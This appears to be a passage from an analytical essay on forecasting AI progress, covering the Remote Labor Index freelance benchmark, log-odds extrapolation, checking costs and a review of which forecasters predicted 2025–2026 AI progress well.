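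An agent receives the client's description and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The judges agreed with each other 94% of the time. The benchmark leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months for the result.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Judges found poor quality in 46% of the AI work they reviewed, missing parts in 36% and damaged or unusable files in 18%. One failure was an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

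By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the company's newest model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

Part of the rise came from better conditions. At launch, an agent could spend $30 on each project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the July limit as $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Agents could also work for up to 24 hours, and a separate critic agent sent poor work back for revision. These changes are legitimate, since a real customer could make them. But another fivefold increase would raise the $150 limit to $750, well above the price of a typical project.

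The index also provides a direct test of automatic grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while people scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this. The AI judge still ranked the AI models almost correctly, so automatic scores may be better for comparing models than for estimating how much work they can do.

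On these projects, AI was no less likely to succeed on work that had taken people longer. Ord's and Hilton's models both depend on task length, so neither would predict these results well. AI can finish some illustrations in minutes where a person would need hours, but it cannot reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Kwa mentions a similar result from OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, on which the price of a programming job did not predict whether AI could do it.

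### When the index might reach 90%

By Epoch AI's log-odds method, the best score would reach 90% around September 2027. The log-odds of the best score rose from −3.66 to −0.35 in a little over 12 months, or about 0.27 a month. At that rate, they would take about ten more months to reach 2.20, which corresponds to a score of 90%.

Two points are weak evidence for this, because a straight line always fits two points perfectly and the fit gives no estimate of the error. The July score helps a little, since the line gives about 18% for that date and the actual score was 15.8%. But the first point is based on six projects, and the last depends on a single model. If Anthropic had not released Fable 5.2, the best score would have been 21.3%, and the same calculation would give spring 2028.

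The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news report, the Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months. At that rate, it would reach 83% in February 2027 and an impossible 165% in May. The log-odds line gives 61% for February, so the next few results should show which curve is closer.

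The score may also have a ceiling below 100%. To pass, the AI's work must be rated at least as highly as a professional's, and judges would not always rate one professional's work as highly as another's. In METR's study of code changes, reviewers accepted 68% of repairs by human programmers. If a second freelancer's version of these projects would pass 80% of the time, a score of 90% would be superhuman, and AI could take over such work without reaching it.

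### Is the gap closing quickly?

The index is also the best evidence for the objection that all these cautions will soon be out of date. It was meant to show how far AI's practical work lagged behind its benchmark scores, but the best result on it rose more than sixteenfold within about a year. Scores on other tests of practical ability are also rising fast. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October 2026.

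Agents may also be getting better at learning while they work. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* (2026) describes EdgeBench, a ByteDance benchmark made of tasks on which older and newer models do about equally well at first. Researchers measured how quickly each model then improved and found that this speed doubled every three months. But Epoch AI saw little learning in its board-game test, so the result may depend on the kind of task.

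The objection seems right about work that a customer can easily check and send back. Forecasters who add many years for reliability in such fields will probably be too cautious. The objection is less convincing for work in which mistakes are serious. If the log-odds trend continues, the index would take about nine months to go from 90% to 99% and almost as long again to reach 99.9%. But the evidence is worst in that range, and the last failures may have different causes from the first.

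### How to adjust a forecast

A forecaster can allow for the gap between benchmark scores and reliable work without guessing a single discount to apply to the scores. The first step is to choose whether to forecast one success, a high benchmark score, reliable work or wide use. An example of reliable work is an AI service that does ordinary freelance projects and satisfies 95% of its clients.

The next step is to forecast scores on the benchmark closest to that work, with a range of dates instead of one. For the Remote Labor Index, the calculations above put a score of 90% between autumn 2027 and spring 2028, but with so few results, a range from mid-2027 to 2030 would be safer. It also helps to check how many tasks a trend depends on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the progress on METR's chart in 2025 fell between one and four hours, a range in which the suite had just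 14 tasks.

Past cases then suggest how long the lag between the benchmark and dependable use might be.

| Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success on METR's one-hour tasks, February 2025 | 80% success on tasks of about 70 minutes, February 2026 | 1 year |
| 50% success on METR's tasks of two to four hours, April to August 2025 | 46% success on OpenAI's own research tasks of that length, October 2026 | 14 to 18 months |
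| Waymo's cars drive on public roads, 2009 | Benjie Holson can buy a ride, 2024 | 15 years |

These cases are too few to average, but they show that the lag depends strongly on how much harm a mistake does. A bad logo does much less harm than a car crash, so a lag of one to three years seems reasonable for freelance work. Adding this lag to the benchmark range gives dates from 2028 to 2033. A forecast of wide use would also have to include the time companies need to reorganise.

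Retries and human checking can make an unreliable system useful much earlier. Suppose that a person checks the AI's work, which takes a share c of the time needed to do the job, and does the job alone if the work is bad. If the AI succeeds with probability p and the check is perfect, the person spends on average

c + (1 − p)

of the original time. The AI therefore saves labour whenever p is greater than c. With a success rate of 41% and a check that takes 10% of the time, it saves 31% of the labour. A second independent attempt would raise the saving to about 49%. If checking takes half as long as the job, the same AI wastes time.

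Freelance projects are a favourable case partly because the results can be checked quickly. The judges of the Remote Labor Index needed 11 minutes on average to check work on projects that had taken people 29 hours, although they had a professional's version to compare it with. Checking a set of accounts may take almost as long as preparing them. Because agents are poor at recognising their own mistakes, a person has to check everything, which adds to the time.

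People who work with AI also gain less than benchmark scores suggest. Nadgir and colleagues had people reproduce the results of 20 research papers, with or without an agent. The agent only roughly halved the time needed, even though the best agents scored almost perfectly on the benchmark for this kind of work. The true gain was probably larger, since a fifth of the people without an agent hit the three-hour limit before finishing.

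Finally, the resolution criteria should refer to real outcomes. For the freelance example, a forecaster could require that by December 31, 2031:

- a freelance platform or an outside auditor has published results for at least 10,000 paid projects, drawn at random from those that clients gave to an AI service;
- the projects cover at least ten kinds of work, and no person did, checked or corrected any of it before delivery;
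- clients accepted at least 95% of the projects, and asked for refunds no more often than they did with human freelancers on similar work.

The random sample prevents a company from reporting only its easiest jobs. Platforms already keep most of the records such a test needs, and in November 2026 OpenAI and Upwork published *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study of demand for freelance work. Demand alone would be a poor measure of reliability because it also depends on prices and habits. At the present pace, the forecast seems somewhat more likely than not to come true. Most of the doubt is about the lag and whether anyone will publish the results.

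## Who forecast AI progress well, and why others missed

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most and AI experts by less, while leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. If this bias persists, anyone forecasting AI progress through 2031 should predict earlier dates. But people who scored other forecasts got different results.

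### The largest misses

The worst forecasts were about mathematics. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran a survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. The Navier–Stokes result came 21 months after the survey.

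A median of 2054 doesn't rule out an early success. Someone who assumes the same chance every year, and a 50% chance within 29 years, gives about a 5% chance to the first two years. This miss alone therefore doesn't prove the researchers reasoned badly.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a similar question in August and September 2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and 20% by 2030. Nine-tenths of the panel gave about 45% or less for 2027. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the result. Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

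The cautious experts had sensible reasons. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve another by the end of 2027 was about 9%, so 10% for AI was already slightly above the historical rate. In January 2025, Google DeepMind's chief executive said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. The optimists relied on that statement, but OpenAI solved one before they did.

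LEAP's benchmark forecasts were also too low. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and that only 23% expected a score of 90% or more. The best score was 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

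### Scoring one forecast

An older tournament shows how much such misses cost. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament report gives the results for the 38 questions that have resolved. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025, so the outcome counts as 1 and the Brier scores are

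superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25, which is much better. If AI had failed, the two groups would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007, so saying 8.6% instead of 2.3% would have worsened the experts' score by less than 0.01. Because AI succeeded, it improved their score by 0.12. The higher of two probabilities has the better expected score whenever the true chance is above their midpoint, here about 5.5%.

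The tournament had three other questions about AI, on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. If each counts as a yes-or-no question about whether AI would achieve the result it did, superforecasters average 0.82 over all four questions and experts average 0.58. Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time.

Over all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were also far too optimistic about climate technology, so neither underestimated technological progress in general. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

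### Forecasts that came close

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides the best evidence against Todd's claim about "almost everyone". It reports the results of a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025 about a year ahead.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
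| RE-Bench, research engineering (1 = strong human solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at December's rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

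The errors are easier to compare in log-odds. On that scale, AI improved 1.9 times as much as the median forecaster expected on Cybench, 1.4 times as much on OSWorld, almost exactly as much on FrontierMath and 0.7 times as much on SWE-bench Verified. These forecasters perhaps underestimated progress slightly on average, but by far less than the LEAP panel did.

Some of the forecasters had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast of 40% was therefore based partly on the higher score.

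Even this optimistic group expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. One reason was that the $4.7 billion baseline used an outdated OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI thinks the correct baseline for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still less than the companies earned.

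### Cotra's ten milestones

Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey. In Planned Obsolescence, she says she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, which she predicted would be $17 billion.

For 2026 she tried forecasting in more everyday language. For each of five kinds of task, she set an easier milestone that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of reaching by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored all ten milestones in Planned Obsolescence on August 13.

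| Kind of task | Easier milestone (80%) | Harder milestone (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Met | Not met |
| Organising events | Unclear | Far from met |
| Making videos | Very close | Not met |
| Designing games | Probably met | Not met |
| Mathematics | Met | Unclear, but met "in spirit" |

Cotra thought AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. A Brier score at the end of the year may not show this. Suppose that by December AI has met every easier milestone except the party, and that judges accept the mathematics paper but no other harder milestone. Four of the five 80% forecasts and one of the five 20% forecasts would then have come true, as she said she expected. Her average score would be 0.16, which is what a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets on average from these probabilities. The score depends only on whether AI meets a milestone by the deadline,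 not on whether it does so in May or December.

Two of the ten verdicts, on the party and the mathematics paper, are also matters of opinion.

Her numerical forecasts were less well calibrated. In January she expected the longest 50% time horizon reported in 2026 to be 24 hours, but by early March she considered this clearly too low. She also expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $110 billion by December. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, so she probably underestimated revenue for a second year.

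### How AI 2027 has held up

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has been checked more than most forecasts because it gave numbers for many dates. In February 2026, the self-assessment *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress over the first nine months had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. In a later update, the group calculated that by November AI was speeding up research more than it was in the scenario at that date.

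The first figure depended on how the authors averaged. Seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power. When they averaged within each category first, they got 58–66%. When they counted every prediction equally, they got a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer averaging by category because they are less uncertain about compute than about what AI can do with it. That is reasonable, but someone who wanted to call the scenario a success or a failure could have picked the method that favored their conclusion.

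The scenario wrongly predicted that by the middle of 2026 the public would care much more about AI, China would have merged its AI projects and the leading company would have much better security. It also underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, which seems fair on the pace of AI progress. It described the outcome its authors thought most likely, with dates earlier than their median estimates. Some of them moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. A reader who followed every revision would have been less accurate in early 2026 than one who kept to the original scenario.

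### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) leaves almost the opposite impression from Todd's comparison. The site collects the most prominent public predictions about AI and uses AI models to help grade them. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast of an olympiad gold medal by 2025. The four failures were

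- Geoffrey Hinton's claim in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years;
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025;
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code within months.

All four were too fast. The number of American radiologists rose by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024, between 2014 and 2023.

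Musk has a longer record with driverless cars. He has been giving dates for self-driving Teslas since at least 2013, but Tesla began a limited robotaxi service only in June 2025. By November 2026, its cars were carrying passengers without a safety supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida. Musk was right that driverless Teslas would come, but a business that relied on his dates would have waited many years for them.

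These failures are consistent with Todd's results. The ledger covers famous people's boldest claims, some about jobs, while most of Todd's comparisons use survey medians for test scores. Bold claims attract attention partly because most people think they're wrong, so a list of them will contain many failures even if the typical forecaster is too cautious.

The State of AI Report, a yearly review, has a less selective record that falls in between. It has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 (48%) as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That would be an excellent result if the predicted events were unlikely and a poor one if they were nearly certain, but the report gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell how good it is.

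### How wording changes the verdict

Amodei's forecast about code is the best example of how the verdict on a forecast can depend on its wording. In March 2025, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months (Preston Fore, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, 2025).

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim about seven months later. Even reading it generously, as a claim about Anthropic alone, Redwood thought it had not come true. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the claim exactly a year after it was made. The author had expected it to look laughable, but concluded that AI was probably writing at least 90% of all new lines of code.

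A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei* rejected lines of code as a measure and called the forecast false in the relevant sense, since a simple script can produce any number of lines. Another replied that lines are a fairly natural meaning of "amount of code". The forecast was wrong by its deadline. It probably came true six months late if measured in lines, but may still be wrong if what matters is the work that programmers do. Todd found that company leaders' forecasts for six months ahead usually came true in six to 18 months, and on the most generous reading this one did too.

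The Navier–Stokes result also settles LEAP's question, which counts proofs made with substantial help from AI, as this one clearly was. It leaves open Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), for which 17 people gave a median forecast of December 2035. That question requires an AI that operates independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. OpenAI's researchers guided the agents, so this result may never qualify. A question about the prize money would take longer to resolve, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding it.

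The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than evidence does. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation would become fully automatable by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how people understood the questions. The 2022 survey had also put the first date 13 years later. Answers this unstable can show which way opinion is moving, but they are a poor guide to the year in which something will happen.

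People can also misread a survey result. Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of their panel would choose a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030 as closest to reality. The average answer was 23%, which they first reported as the chance the average expert gave to that scenario. But an expert who expected 23% of the panel to choose it would have answered 23% whether they were certain of that share or unsure. The institute corrected its description after readers pointed this out.

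### Why forecasters were too slow

Todd attributes his errors mainly to expecting progress to return partly to its older trend. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about one hour in February 2025. Thirteen months later, the older rate of doubling every seven months would have given 3.6 hours, and the faster rate of doubling every four months would have given 9.5 hours. METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though with a very wide margin of error. Forecasting halfway between the two rates was reasonable after only one year of faster progress, but it became harder to defend as more results matched the faster rate.

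His second explanation is that he read small percentages linearly instead of in log-odds, which made early gains look smaller than they were. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI passed that level within months.

Extrapolating benchmark scores in log-odds would have helped forecasters only if they chose the right starting point, which mattered more than the choice of scale. FrontierMath's top score rose from 2% in early December 2024 to 40.7% a year later. Extending that rise in log-odds gives 94% in about November 2026, very close to when the score actually reached that level. But a forecaster who started from o3's 24%, announced later in December 2024, would have predicted 94% only around the start of 2030.

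Cotra made a similar mistake in her influential 2020 "Bio Anchors" report, which estimated when developers could afford to train human-level AI. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and the price of computing, but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% to a 243-fold one. She based the 30% figure mainly on research on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. Researchers had already made most of the easy improvements to such systems, while frontier methods still had much more room to improve.

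Like Todd, many LEAP experts who gave low chances assumed a large gap between problems with known answers and open ones. One mathematician on the panel contrasted an afternoon of olympiad problems with Millennium problems that "can consume entire careers without a solution." These experts were right that the tasks differ, but wrong to be confident, without any test, that the same training would not help with open problems. By late 2025 GPT-5 had solved a minor open problem, which was a good reason to reconsider.

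Who was on the panels is a weaker explanation. Only 20 of LEAP's 339 original experts worked at one of five leading AI companies, where staff can see new models months before the public. But Murphy and colleagues found little difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry. The 421 people in Epoch AI's survey did well, though most were early in their careers. Following the field closely and extending recent trends may have helped more than working at a leading AI company. Company leaders forecast capabilities more accurately partly because they know what they're about to release, but they also gain from sounding optimistic.

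### Should forecasters simply shorten their dates?

One problem with moving every expert's date for AI closer is that nobody knows by how much. The researchers' median forecast for a Millennium-type problem was about 29 years away, but the event took 21 months, about a seventeenth of the forecast wait. LEAP's median date for AGI, 2050, was 24 years away at the time of the forecast. Dividing that by 17 would put AGI in autumn 2027. Some forecasters do expect something like AGI around then, but a mistake about mathematics, one of AI's best subjects, is no evidence for it. Amodei's forecast about code was also wrong, but it was too early, by at least six months.

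There is also less evidence than the long list of beaten forecasts suggests. Most of them cover the same 18 months, and the same cause, the training of reasoning models, lay behind the gains on nearly every benchmark. If the errors in n forecasts all have a correlation r with each other, together they tell us as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, ten forecasts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. Adding another benchmark from the same period hardly helps. Forecasters would need results from a different period, ideally one in which developers found no new method as productive as reasoning.

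People also tend to score forecasts after something surprising happens. Cotra revisited hers in August because AI was proving dozens of theorems, and Todd wrote in the month OpenAI published 372 results. *AI 2027* looked too fast in February 2026, before most of the year's surprises. A review during a quiet period might well make forecasters look too optimistic again.

Forecasters underestimated the pace of change in mathematics, revenue and many benchmarks, but overestimated it for public concern and radiologists. Todd and most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on growth or employment. Shortening every forecast date in early 2025 would therefore have improved the forecasts for FrontierMath but worsened those for jobs.

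Relying on whoever forecast best recently is not much safer, because accurate forecasts for one year are little help in judging who is right about 2031. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later.

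Simple methods have a better record. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but even it did not clearly beat the trend rule. This supports constant-pace forecasts, if the forecaster measures the pace over a sensible period.

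Although AI reached the simpler milestones early, Cotra does not automatically raise her probabilities for extreme outcomes. She chose those milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

A forecaster can still learn from the past 18 months by changing how much weight each trend gets. Suppose that in early 2025 someone gave equal weight to the older, slower trend and the newer, faster one, and that the scores since then were five times as likely under the faster one. The faster trend now gets a weight of 83% and the slower one 17%. This makes the central forecast date for reaching a benchmark earlier and still leaves a real chance of a slowdown. Employment forecasts remain almost unchanged, because they depend mainly on how quickly companies reorganise, and benchmark scores are little help in predicting that.
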